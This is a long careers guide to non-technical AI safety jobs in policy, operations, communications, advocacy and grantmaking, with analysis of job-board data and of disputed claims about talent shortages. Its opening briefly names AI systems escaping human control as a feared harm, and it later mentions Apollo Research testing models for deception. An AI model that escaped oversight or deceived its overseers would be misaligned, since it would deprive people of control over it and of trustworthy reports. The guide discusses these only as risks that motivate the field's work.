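# Careers in AI safety for people without a technical background

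## What the non-technical jobs are and who recommends them

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, through research, policy or support for either. People in the field worry about harms such as AI systems escaping human control, engineered pandemics that AI makes easier to start, and a company or government gaining so much power from AI that nobody can check it. Technical work includes testing models for dangerous abilities and trying to work out what is happening inside them. Much of the rest is policy, which means designing rules for AI companies and persuading governments to adopt them. The employers are nonprofits, university groups, public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and teams inside the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

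Like other employers, AI safety organisations need people to hire staff, run events, manage budgets and explain the work to outsiders. A non-technical role is one whose main tasks need no training in machine learning, programming or mathematics. It may still need knowledge of AI risk, so applicants who take "non-technical" to mean "no knowledge of AI required" will misjudge many vacancies.

### How much the jobs require people to know about AI

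An accountant at an AI safety nonprofit does much the same work as an accountant at any other charity and needs almost no knowledge of AI. The same is true of other well-defined jobs, such as building an HR or IT system. Better-defined jobs usually require less prior knowledge of AI safety, according to *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a career review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact work.

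Hiring on those terms has drawbacks, though. A former head of AI Safety ANZ, a small regional group, also used the example of an accountant in the comments on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, a write-up of interviews with people who run AI safety organisations. An accountant who doesn't follow the field's strategy may be fine as long as they only do accounts. But the employer can't easily promote them, and another organisation may later recruit them for a job that requires understanding that strategy.

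A programme manager's tasks can look just as ordinary. Someone running a fellowship (a fixed-term, usually funded training placement) books rooms, keeps to a budget and chases late forms. But the same person may also decide which applicants to admit, which experts to invite and what would count as success, and those decisions depend on a view of which risks matter and who is already working on them. People in the field use the word *context* for this working knowledge of AI risk, the field's organisations and their strategies. Good professional judgement from elsewhere may not carry over because, as 80,000 Hours points out, a team that thinks humanity could go extinct within ten years will probably spend its money and time differently from a normal nonprofit.

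(Context is separate from *mission alignment*, which is a candidate's commitment to the organisation's goal. It's quite possible to care a great deal about AI risk and have no idea who works on what.)

Research managers plan projects with researchers, set goals, help people who are stuck and review drafts, so they have to follow the research at least roughly. People disagree about how closely. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, which draws on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, co-director of the research training programme MATS, says that a good research manager needs some familiarity with the research but often needn't be a great researcher, and that former project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job well. In *AI safety is maturing*, one participant thought that a strong project manager without a background close to the research would struggle,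 while another thought that such a person could pick up the context in weeks and that seniority mattered more. That piece draws on only seven interviews and one written response, so the question isn't settled, and the safest assumption for an applicant is that the answer varies by employer.

People in the field call some of these jobs *hard ops* and others *soft ops*. Hard ops is specialist administration, such as finance, law and payroll. Soft ops is programme, talent and general management that depends on knowing the field. People who make this distinction usually argue that an organisation can hire an experienced professional from any sector for hard ops, but that someone in soft ops will miss opportunities or make bad decisions without knowing the field.

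The line is blurry in practice. *Recruiting Associate / Specialist*, a May 2026 job advertisement from 80,000 Hours, describes an operations team of 15 full-time staff who run HR, finance, legal matters, the office, events and recruiting. A recruiting lead has to notice when an impressive candidate misunderstands the organisation's work, so 80,000 Hours wants the lead to know that work especially well, even though recruiting sounds like a branch of HR and therefore like hard ops. Outsiders can still get jobs that need this context. Joping Chai, a panellist at the event *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, worked at BCG X, the shopping platform Shopee and Singapore's Public Service Division before becoming people and operations manager at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

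*Generalist* is the field's word for people who run projects, teams and organisations instead of doing research. The word is slightly unfortunate, because many "generalists" have spent a decade getting good at one trade. Another commenter on *AI safety is maturing* objected that each of these roles is a specialism in its own right, and the person who replied conceded that the term was only shorthand. Policy staff, writers, campaigners and grantmakers (who find and assess projects for a funder to pay for) often aren't called generalists, but most of them, like the programme manager, need context to do the job well and don't need to write code.

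### The guides

80,000 Hours publishes the most material for people without a technical background. In its article *AI safety needs more than engineers*, a staff member called Avital recalls assuming that the field had no use for a writer who liked talking to people, and studying medieval history instead. She advises readers to start with what other people come to them for, match that to a type of role, learn what is happening in AI and what the risks are, and then show the skill to strangers through a reworked CV, testimonials or a few published posts.

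Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, made a broader case for non-technical work in a May 2026 interview with his colleague Zershaaneh Qureshi. Todd still ranks loss of control among the most important and neglected risks, but he compares the coming changes to the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, and thinks much of the work they require isn't machine-learning research. Addressing concentration of power, for example, takes people who understand politics and institutions. Todd said that organisations say they need help with management, HR, accounting, finding offices and hiring, and that anyone who has worked in business might have the skills. He thought people could move into operations, communications or policy in "just a couple of months", even without a background in AI. He suggested a course of reading, conversations with people at target organisations, a portfolio project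 and many applications.

That is much more optimistic than the career review published by his own organisation, 80,000 Hours. The review warns that even people with impressive CVs will probably need to build up AI safety knowledge before they get a senior operations job, and it describes experienced professionals whom employers turn down early for lacking it. The two differ partly because Todd's list groups accounting with management as if they had the same entry requirements. A couple of months might well be enough for an accountant, but probably not for a chief of staff.

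80,000 Hours also gives free individual advice. By September 2026 it offered an AI advisor to anyone and calls with human advisors to people who applied, according to 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*. The application takes about ten minutes. An automated system reviews it first and sometimes makes the decision without human review. The advisors favour people who put social impact near the top of their career goals and want to work on pressing problems, especially AI risk, so someone only curious about the field may not get a call.

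80,000 Hours has a stake in the job market it describes, because it also recruits for it. De Santis's *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* reported in August 2026 that the organisation's headhunters had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the previous quarter, and had helped to place more than 40 people since 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* puts total donations at about £45 million by January 2026, with over £20 million of that from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that also funds AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Going bigger* describes its plan for a 2026 funding call for careers and talent organisations. The advice may be sound, but a recruiter gains from a large pool of applicants even if most of them never get a job, and it is the applicants who lose out when their attempts fail.

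AISafety.com is a directory and gives less advice of its own. *New homepage for AI safety resources* lists its ten resource pages, which include self-study courses, local and online communities, funders, advisors offering guidance calls, jobs, and fieldbuilding projects looking for volunteers (fieldbuilding means recruiting, training and connecting people who work on AI safety). The team found that many regular users knew of only one or two of these pages. A newcomer might get the most from the map, which sorts the field's main organisations, programmes and projects into 16 categories (*Map of AI Safety v2*). The directory of training programmes is also useful, and since its redesign it has shown how high the bar for entry is and what each programme costs or pays (*See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs*).

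Probably Good, another careers nonprofit, covers many causes besides AI and runs a job board. *Relaunching our 1-1 career advising service* offers calls to people at any stage, including those with no plan yet. Successif offers mentoring and training to mid-career professionals, and researches which jobs are worth aiming for.

BlueDot Impact mainly teaches. Its staff spoke to more than ten hiring managers for *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* and concluded that the biggest barrier for capable newcomers is a lack of context. To address this, they recommend BlueDot's own AGI strategy course, which is free and takes 30 hours, and say that employers see it as a strong signal of motivation. That may be true, but BlueDot runs the course, and its staff name no employer who said this.

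Many of the same vacancies appear on several job boards. AISafety.com's jobs page is a filtered subset of the 80,000 Hours database. Most listings on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, which serves a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, come from 80,000 Hours and Probably Good. AI Safety Fundamentals gave up its own board, and its *Working on AI Safety* directs readers to 80,000 Hours instead. 80,000 Hours' choices therefore shape much of what applicants see. For familiar employers and types of role, it normally spends less than a minute on each vacancy. Its staff ask readers to treat a job's absence from the board as a neutral sign.

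### What three years of job postings contain

Between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 3,654 postings in AI safety and security from 540 organisations. Each posting has one or more tags for the main skills involved. The table shows the share of postings with each of the most common tags, for all postings and for the 349 with leadership titles (such as "Director", "Head" or "Chief").

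| Tag | All postings | Leadership postings |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 8.6% |
| Policy | 24.4% | 33.8% |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 2.9% |
| Operations | 19.2% | 35.5% |
| Information security | 18.7% | 6% |
| Management | 14% | 52.4% |
| Strategy (all postings: since June 2024 only) | 12.2% | 27.2% |

Outreach appears on 6.9% of all postings, and legal and finance on 1.2% each. The operations figures are too high because that tag also covered strategy jobs until mid-2024. Applying the later split between the two to earlier postings lowers operations to a rough estimate of about 15% of all postings.

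The leadership column is the encouraging one for non-technical applicants, because few of the people running these organisations seem to need research or engineering as a main skill. But the tags record only the most important skills for each job, so a director's job with no research tag may still require the ability to follow a technical argument.

Elsewhere the tags make the field look more open than it is to people without research experience. A posting can have several tags, which is why the shares add up to well over 100%. A quarter of all postings are tagged policy, but nearly half of those (414 of 890) are also tagged research, so they may not be open to, say, a former parliamentary aide who has never written a research paper. Of the 44 legal postings, 27 are also tagged policy and 25 research, which suggests that employers more often want someone to study AI law than to handle contracts.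 By contrast, 27 of the 43 finance postings are also tagged operations, so an accountant may end up running the office as well.

The 1.2% may understate how much the field uses accountants and lawyers. Small organisations often hand payroll and tax to outside firms and never advertise a post. The 80,000 Hours board lists only safety, policy and security roles at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a finance or events job at either company would not normally appear. Employers also fill many jobs without advertising, by hiring people they already know, and senior posts are probably the most likely to be filled this way. The number of postings can also differ from the number of jobs, since an employer may advertise the same vacancy twice or hire several people from a single notice.

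The mix of jobs also varies by employer. Outreach is on 21% of the 440 postings from nonprofits, three times its share of the whole board. Of the 645 postings from the big AI companies, only 42 have the operations tag and 90 the policy tag, while almost half list information security. No tag separates hard ops from soft ops, so an applicant can't tell from the count how many of the operations jobs require context.

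Most importantly, job postings show only what employers are looking for. A vacancy counts once whether it attracts four hundred applicants or none, so a job with a common tag may still be very hard to get.

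## What each kind of work involves and whom it suits

### Policy

Policy jobs can suit very different people. A think-tank researcher may spend months on one question and then write up the findings for officials. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* lists several think tanks, including RAND in the US and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in the UK. An aide to a member of the US Congress covers whatever the office has to deal with that week, and AI may be one subject among ten. Policy staff at an AI company help write its safety rules and respond to governments' proposals.

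A 2026 fellowship listed on the *Opportunities Board* is a fair example of work inside a government department. The fellow spends about a year at the California Department of Technology, gathering the views of interested groups, contributing to reports for the legislature and advising on the safety of the most advanced AI systems. The fellowship pays $90,000 to $110,000 a year.

Much of policy work is getting on with people, because politicians can't become experts on everything they vote on and so rely on people they trust. In 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*, one expert tells would-be policy staff, "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages." 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* says that a policy master's, a law degree or a PhD helps with senior US posts, but that experience in industry or technical research is often worth more than a generic policy background.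 It advises most people against starting in a low-level civil service job, because promotion to an influential post usually takes a long time.

Some people can rule out parts of this work immediately. Most US federal jobs require citizenship and living in or near Washington. Green card holders can get some jobs in Congress, and many think tanks hire non-citizens. EU policy work usually means living in Brussels. Security clearances can take many months, and current marijuana use generally disqualifies applicants, even in states where it's legal. Many US jobs are also partisan, and a past donation to one party can rule out jobs with the other. It's worth checking these requirements before spending months reading about AI.

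Policy work involves long hours and high staff turnover, but the worst drawback may be the uncertainty. Someone can spend years getting a policy adopted and still not know whether it helped, and bad policies are hard to reverse. Most colleagues in government will be there for reasons other than AI safety.

An easy way to test whether this work suits someone is to ask people in these jobs for a short conversation. 80,000 Hours says that 20 to 30 such chats isn't unusual for someone trying to break into a new part of Washington, and anyone who dreads them after the first few has learned something useful about their fit. Fellowships are a better test but much harder to get. Horizon places people in US federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute*, a machine-compiled page and so only a rough guide, gives a total of more than 150 placements, with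 over 90% of fellows moving into full-time policy work. Talos prepares people for European AI policy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US research nonprofit, advertised an $18,000 research fellowship on the *Opportunities Board* in 2026, with remote work as an option. One earlier round of its fellowship drew thousands of applications, so a place is too unlikely to plan around.

### Operations and fieldbuilding

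A chief operating officer helps set an organisation's strategy and then builds the hiring, pay and management systems that the strategy needs. One expert compared the job to strategy consulting, except that the chief operating officer stays to carry out the advice. A chief of staff frees up one executive's time, sometimes by sitting in on meetings and managing an inbox, and sometimes by taking over whole projects. One chief of staff told 80,000 Hours about leading a hiring round and drafting the chief executive's public communications.

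Recruiters approach possible candidates, run hiring rounds and design work tests, which are tasks that resemble the job. Good recruiters also refer strong runners-up to other organisations. Programme managers often come up with the fellowships or events they run.

For senior jobs, 80,000 Hours describes a top candidate as someone who led operations while an organisation grew from a handful of staff to 30 or more, or from 30 to 100 or more. The growth matters because five people can agree on pay and priorities over lunch, but 30 need managers and written policies, and someone has to introduce these without frustrating the staff. This experience isn't a minimum requirement. Senior work in consulting, technology or recruiting also counts, as does running a programme fairly independently inside a large company.

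Fieldbuilding overlaps with operations but includes more teaching and advising. A fieldbuilder might write a course, match newcomers with mentors or manage a group of researchers. Employers want people who understand the basics of AI safety, are good with others and can switch between tasks, and they don't ask for a particular credential. Jake McKinnon of 80,000 Hours says, "If you think you'd be good at almost anything, do fieldbuilding," but this advice is too broad to help someone decide.

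Both kinds of work get little public credit, and small organisations may give a senior manager some of the admin. Fieldbuilding is also hard to leave, because experience such as organising an AI policy fellowship means little to most outside employers. 80,000 Hours finds that people move from research or policy into fieldbuilding more easily than they move back. The simplest way to test whether the work suits someone is to organise one talk or discussion dinner. Someone who enjoys finding the speaker but resents chasing replies may prefer teaching to operations. People can also help run a course part-time. MATS started as a part-time project by Stanford students.

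The main argument for fieldbuilding is that one person can bring many others into the field. 80,000 Hours illustrates it with BlueDot Impact, which has seven staff and has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021. Nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety jobs. 80,000 Hours supposes that the courses made each of those people only around 10% more likely to join the field, and concludes that BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers:

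1,000 people × 10% = 100 careers, or about 14 for each member of staff.

The 1,000 is a count, but the 10% is an assumption, and the answer rises and falls in proportion to it.

| Assumed effect | Careers credited to BlueDot | Careers per member of staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 100 | 14 |
| 30% | 300 | 43 |

By this arithmetic, the staff would match seven ordinary careers with an effect of just 0.7%, so the general idea holds even under quite a pessimistic assumption. The size of the benefit is much less certain. People who sign up for an AI safety course are already interested, and many would have found a job in the field anyway. But when Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, over 60% named a specific fieldbuilding project as one of the most important influences on their path. That makes 10% believable. However, people aren't very good at judging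 what they would otherwise have done, and we can't tell from the survey how many would have joined without the project.

The calculation also counts each job as one whole career gained. If another good candidate would have taken the job, the gain is only the difference between the two people. Dividing by seven leaves out any former staff and the people who help teach the courses. The most important figure for an applicant is how much an eighth employee would add, which could be far less than 14 careers.

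### Communications

Communications staff at a research organisation spend much of their time making other people's work readable. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, used the *Opportunities Board* to advertise a job for a writer and editor at $150,000 to $180,000 a year. The job involves turning technical drafts into clear articles, writing pieces from colleagues' outlines and setting editorial standards. A candidate needs to follow the argument well enough to notice when simplifying a sentence has made it false.

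Journalists find their own stories and work for an editor. Tarbell, a nonprofit that trains journalists to cover AI, places fellows at outlets such as Bloomberg, The Guardian and Time. Its 2024 call for applicants offered a one-year programme with a nine-month placement and a stipend of up to $50,000, and described newsroom experience as "desirable but not essential". Competition is stiff. *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, by a staff member, describes a job that includes vetting more than 2,000 applications.

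Video work includes research, scriptwriting, filming and promotion. The Frame Fellowship supports people who want to make videos about AI safety. The effects of such videos are hard to measure. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) counts 14 videos that the campaign group ControlAI made with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers in total, but those subscribers may not have watched the videos or changed their minds because of them.

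Applicants for journalism jobs should think early about the tension between reporting and advocacy. Tarbell promoted journalism partly as a way to drive engagement with policy proposals and safety standards, which many editors would call advocacy. A reporter who cares about AI risk still has to publish stories that embarrass AI safety organisations. A communications officer has the opposite problem, because the employer decides what to publish. Anyone unsure which they'd prefer could write 800 words on a technical report, then ask a friend who doesn't follow AI to read them and explain the report back. If the friend can do that, the writer could pitch a piece to a small outlet.

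### Advocacy and elections

Advocates try to get specific people to take a specific action. They may meet legislators, negotiate amendments or persuade other groups to sign a letter. An organising director recruits volunteers and plans protests or phone campaigns, while an in-house lawyer may draft a bill. Employers include Encode AI, which lobbies US lawmakers, and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to training the most powerful AI systems and relies heavily on volunteers.

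80,000 Hours considers working for a legislator or government the best preparation for advocacy, followed by public relations and communications. Experience campaigning on another issue, such as animal welfare, also helps. Some advocates told 80,000 Hours that candidates overestimate how much AI expertise they need. Temperament may matter more, since people who hate adapting their message to an audience, or who would see a bill with only half of what they wanted as a defeat, probably won't enjoy the work.

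ControlAI provides the best-documented example of the daily work. It aims to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Its UK advisers contact politicians who have usually never heard of them, explain why AI might cause human extinction, and ask the politicians to sign a public statement. Its staff also advise on debates and legislation, including a 2026 amendment that would let the government order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency.

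lgonza and a co-author compared the results with eight other UK campaigns. With about three staff on parliamentary work, ControlAI collected 125 signatures in the 16 months to May 2026. About half of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign signed after a meeting. More than 10,000 emails from UK subscribers, by contrast, produced an estimated five to ten signatures. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they declare the conflict of interest.

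They put ControlAI's rate at about 94 politicians a year, slightly ahead of the People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership that signed up 87 MPs in about a year. But this comparison is too kind to ControlAI. Its total includes 32 members of devolved legislatures, and only about half of the other 93 signatories are MPs, with the rest in the House of Lords. That leaves roughly 47 MPs in 16 months, or 35 a year. (The People's Pledge did have well-connected leaders and an issue that voters already knew about, so 35 a year may still be impressive.)

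Getting politicians' signatures is also much less than getting a law passed. MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence, but private members' bills like this one very rarely pass, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The 125 signatures also don't show how many politicians would vote for a ban, because the politicians signed a call for binding regulation, and ControlAI now argues for prohibition, as its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains.

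California offers better evidence that advocacy can affect a law. Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, another advocacy group, helped to get an ambitious AI safety bill through the state legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Much of their coalition and preparation carried over to a narrower bill, SB-53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. To get it passed, its sponsor limited it to the largest AI companies and dropped a requirement for outside audits. So a losing campaign can still be useful. But legislators, an expert panel and the AI companies also shaped the law, and nobody can say exactly how much the advocates contributed.

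Campaigners can also put pressure on companies directly. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that companies care about looking responsible because they compete fiercely for staff. He wants more investigators, campaign organisers and experts who can brief journalists. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter that halted the company's use of AI for military targeting. Such victories may not last, as Google has since agreed to let the US government use its models for "all lawful purposes".

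The main argument against public campaigning is that it can backfire on people other than the campaigner. One bad meeting can make a lawmaker less willing to see the next AI safety group, and a campaign that ties the issue to one party gives the other a reason to oppose it. Too much caution is also a problem, because advocates who never mention the worst risks can't expect politicians to act on them. There is better evidence for private briefings than for protests, but it mainly shows that briefings win support. It is much harder to establish whether that support reduces the danger. A sensible applicant would look closely at a group's tactics as well as its goal before joining.

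Electoral work is easier to enter. Campaigns hire people to organise volunteers, raise money, analyse data and deal with the press, and 80,000 Hours' *US electoral politics* says no particular experience is essential. But the jobs are short, badly paid and often in another city, and working for one party makes it harder to work for the other later. Running for office is much riskier, because it can take years of full-time work, often without a salary, and most campaigns lose.

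Staff on a campaign that focuses on AI may also face awkward questions about why employees of an AI company are donating to it. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that Anthropic employees had made 302 political donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026, and appeared to favour candidates who want stricter AI rules.

Volunteering is an easy way to test one's fit for both advocacy and electoral work. Most campaigns will take a volunteer within a few weeks, and people can learn a lot about their fit from an evening of phoning strangers.

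### Grantmaking

Part of a grantmaker's job is assessing incoming proposals, which people in the field call passive grantmaking. One call for proposals can bring in 500. The grantmaker reads the plan, talks to people who have worked with the applicant and writes a recommendation for a senior colleague or donor. They can also suggest funding only part of the project, or promise more money if it reaches certain milestones.

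Active grantmaking begins with a gap that nobody has applied to fill. The grantmaker works out what the field is missing and looks for someone to do it. Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient Giving, suggested that IAPS branch out from research and start a policy fellowship. IAPS had already considered the idea, but Hazell's advice and a grant settled the matter, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. (The author of that review used to work at Coefficient Giving and interviewed its staff, so it's a friendly account.)

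Other employers include Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation, where Hazell now works. Candidates need a good grasp of AI safety and a record of judging people well, perhaps from hiring, investing or managing. Clear writing matters because somebody else usually has to approve the grant.

Grantmakers have a lot of power, and honest feedback is hard for them to get. Applicants flatter them and may treat a passing remark as a condition of funding. Grantmakers also have to refuse people whose jobs depend on the money, and they can't publish much of their work. To try the job, a reader could take five grants from the reports that Effective Altruism Funds publishes, write down what they would want to know before renewing each one, and look up what happened to the projects. The job probably doesn't suit someone who finds it maddening to decide with so little information.

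Critics of the funders, including rejected applicants, think grantmakers' backgrounds are too narrow. They say that in mid-2025 almost nobody handling AI safety grants at five major funders had made grants outside effective altruism, and few had worked in political advocacy. Many had come from research, so the critics suspect them of favouring research proposals over lobbying. They also want funders to publish criteria and score applications against them, as funders in other fields often do. For example, a funder might give a homelessness programme up to three points for getting its clients health insurance.

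One objection to policy work is that it gives very weak feedback about what succeeded. A policy group can count its meetings with officials, but that doesn't show whether it made a catastrophe less likely. If funders reward meetings, groups will hold more of them. 80,000 Hours says AI safety grantmakers mostly rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, colleagues' views and the results of similar grants.

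This is a reasonable objection to mechanical scoring, but a weak reason for hiring from such a small circle. If feedback is weak, years of making AI safety grants won't have taught grantmakers much about which policy projects work, and a former legislative aide may be better than they are at spotting a lobbying plan that would fail. 80,000 Hours says that someone who has made grants at a major foundation could be a strong candidate without a formal background in AI safety, as long as they learn the basics.

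## How strong the evidence is that more people are needed

Many AI safety organisations grew out of effective altruism, and people in that movement have announced a shortage of non-technical staff before. Todd and Duda (2018), in *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism*, argued that operations was among the most valuable work anyone in the movement could do. A bottleneck is the shortage that most limits what a field can do, so that relieving it helps more than adding anything else. (Strictly speaking there can only be one at a time, but people in the field use the word for almost anything scarce.)

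Much of the evidence came from a 2017 survey of the movement's leaders, reported in the current version of 80,000 Hours' *Operations management*. When asked which skills their own organisation and the wider movement needed, the leaders gave operations a combined score of 23, behind management and generalist research (33 each) and government and policy expertise (29). Operations staff were therefore in demand, but not unusually so.

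A shortage of operations staff can be real for some employers and still end before a newcomer is ready to help. In 2020, 80,000 Hours edited its article on operations work, and it later added a note at the top. More people had become interested in operations, partly because of the article, and the remaining jobs had become more competitive. Someone who read the original in 2018 and spent two years retraining would have faced that competition. Then funding grew, and the article now says that organisations need more operations people again. People involved in hiring disagreed about this around the start of 2022. A manager who had hired for two fully remote organisations had never seen a shortage, while a recruiter at Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) could think of more than ten organisations or projects that were struggling to hire.

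### The case for a shortage of generalists

In 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run AI safety organisations. They had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens with context (Barnes, 2025, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*). But Barnes doesn't say how many leaders named each group or how many vacancies they had, so we can't tell how large each shortage is.

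Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, and Constellation, which hosts and trains people in Berkeley, made a broader case in April 2026. They argued that generalists are harder to find than researchers and that the shortage of them is now what holds the field back. They based this on two years of running training programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior people. They were also announcing a new programme for generalists, the Generator Residency, so they had a reason to stress the need for one.

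They counted about 20 research fellowships, which they expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, but only seven or so fellowships for everyone else, with about 300 places. A would-be researcher can take a course, do a couple of fellowships and apply for junior jobs, while a would-be generalist typically runs a university group and hopes to be hired. Employers don't want to trust untested people with important work, and generalists have few ways to show what they can do.

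Kairos and Constellation also say that the field has a few thousand researchers and only a few hundred people in other jobs. This difference in size may explain some of the gap between 2,000 and 300, because a group ten times as large needs more trainees just to replace the people who leave. The table compares the number of trainees with the number of people already doing the work, using 2,250 as the midpoint for research fellows and three possible readings of "a few".

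| Assumed size of the field | Research fellows per researcher | Other fellows per non-research worker |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 researchers, 400 others | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 3,000 researchers, 300 others | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4,000 researchers, 200 others | 0.56 | 1.5 |

On two of the three readings, non-research roles have more trainees than research roles do, so the fellow counts alone don't show that generalists are in shorter supply. The counts are also imprecise. The "research" group includes policy fellowships at IAPS and GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, and some of those fellows will go on to non-technical jobs. Some people may also be counted twice in the research total, since people often do one fellowship to get into another.

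Kairos and Constellation have a better argument when they look at what the 300 are training for. Most of the seven programmes prepare journalists, video makers, founders or policy staff, which does little for an organisation that needs a programme manager. For fieldbuilding, they could point only to a few places on Constellation's Astra Fellowship and to Pathfinder, a fellowship for university organisers, most of whom still want to be researchers. They estimate that these routes lead to only five to ten fieldbuilding hires a year. That seems very low if the field is to grow quickly, but the argument would be more convincing with a count of unfilled jobs.

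Their most striking claim is that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified people, while a non-research vacancy may attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five from qualified people. This is direct evidence about hiring, and it's more relevant than the number of fellowships. But it comes from experience and anecdotes at unnamed organisations, and the claim depends on what "qualified" means.

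### Plenty of applicants, few who meet the bar

An employer may receive hundreds of applications and still find few people who meet its requirements. Suppose 300 people apply for a job and three are qualified. The average applicant has a 1 in 300 chance of being hired, but each qualified applicant has a 1 in 3 chance. Employers' complaints that they struggle to find qualified people and applicants' complaints that jobs are nearly impossible to get can therefore both be accurate.

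Whether the field needs a particular person depends on whether they meet the hiring bar and how many other applicants do. If nobody else meets it, a qualified applicant fills a job that would have stayed empty. If five others meet it, a sixth who is hired adds only the difference between their work and that of the person who would otherwise have got the job. If someone is well below the bar, their application does nothing to relieve the shortage, however serious it is.

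Kairos and Constellation define a qualified applicant as someone with general competence, strong mission alignment and meaningful context. For the jobs they had in mind, that meant more context than a BlueDot course provides. But for work outside technical research, several leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough for talented people, or for those with one to three years of relevant experience. Barnes also reports that one to three years of policy experience is plenty for a newcomer to start having an effect.

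Perhaps the two groups were thinking of different jobs. Kairos and Constellation leave out hard ops, and running a fellowship probably takes more context than editing a newsletter. But employers may also disagree about how much context a job needs, in which case some could ease their own shortage by asking for less. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing* who runs a career bootcamp was surprised that experienced professionals were scarce, because the bootcamp attracts plenty of them.

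Frustrated applicants usually object that if employers were desperate, they would hire promising people and teach them the rest. A commenter on *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a February 2026 discussion, said that organisations with an urgent problem and money available should hire as technology companies did during the pandemic, creating more jobs, growing faster and being more willing to train people who aren't perfect fits. Another commenter, NickLaing, pointed to the mismatch between telling people that the world needs them to work on AI and having too few jobs for even half of the good ones. Claims of a desperate shortage are hard to reconcile with cases like that of a freelance web designer who spent about six months on unpaid projects for AI safety groups and still had no paid contract.

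Part of employers' answer is that they lack people to do the teaching. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. They described plenty of talented junior researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many people before the quality of the mentoring drops, so organisations hire those who need little supervision, even when they have money for more staff. They also rely heavily on references from people they trust, because they have little time to spend on a bad hire.

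The same thing could easily happen with generalists. A chief operating officer who already manages eight people can't also teach a newcomer how the field works. This explains why organisations can't train many people at once, but not why newcomers who do useful work for them should go unpaid. AI safety has enough money to pay for short trial projects, and some people MATS Research interviewed suggested four-week work trials for this purpose.

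The MATS interviews also weaken Kairos and Constellation's claim that a shortage of generalists limits the field most, because MATS Research found that organisations were held back by a lack of senior researchers. All three run training programmes, and each has found a shortage close to its own line of work. The findings do overlap, since the people MATS Research interviewed expected growing demand for staff who manage projects across organisations and turn technical work into action, especially in policy. MATS Research did few policy interviews, so this evidence is weaker than its findings on research. For policy jobs, the missing skill was usually direct experience of how government works. Seniority probably matters more than whether someone is a researcher. An experienced manager would help whether the main shortage is of generalists or senior researchers, while a recent graduate with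 no context might add to the supervision problem.

The Generator Residency is a reasonable attempt to address this. It gives people three months, a project budget and mentors, which is much better than asking them to prove themselves for free. Its first cohort had 27 residents, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, and two of them used their time to organise a workshop for experienced professionals who want to move into AI safety. The organisers hope to place most of the residents who want jobs by August 2027, 12 months after the programme ends. If they succeed, it will suggest that the main obstacle was a lack of training. If capable graduates still can't get hired, the shortage of jobs will look more important.

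### The dispute over grantmakers

The argument about grantmakers is unusually detailed because funders and their critics debated it in public. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guessed that only 30 to 60 people worldwide assess AI safety grants full-time, though he spent just 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. He said that while he worked at Coefficient Giving, good proposals sat in a queue or were rejected because nobody had time to look at them properly.

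Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, wrote in May 2026 in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in their first year. He added that without that person, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. When a strong candidate turned down an offer, Coefficient often hired nobody instead.

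The $30 million figure is believable. Coefficient expected to give about $1 billion to AI work in 2026, and even if 60 people shared that equally, each would handle about $17 million. But the figure applies mainly to Coefficient, and 80,000 Hours says that junior grantmakers elsewhere probably won't move that much. It also doesn't measure how much good a new grantmaker adds. If the money would otherwise go out a year later, the new hire adds the benefit of spending it sooner, plus any improvement in the choice of projects. That extra year matters much more to someone who thinks AI could transform the world within a few years than to someone who expects it to take decades.

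The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes assessed grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), had earlier asked Hazell why funders couldn't just hire some of the many bright young people who wanted to help. Hazell had replied that the shortage was mainly of relatively senior people, perhaps with six or more years of experience. Alexander thought the advertisements should say so, because otherwise thousands of people would respond to a plea for help, put a lot of work into their applications and get turned away.

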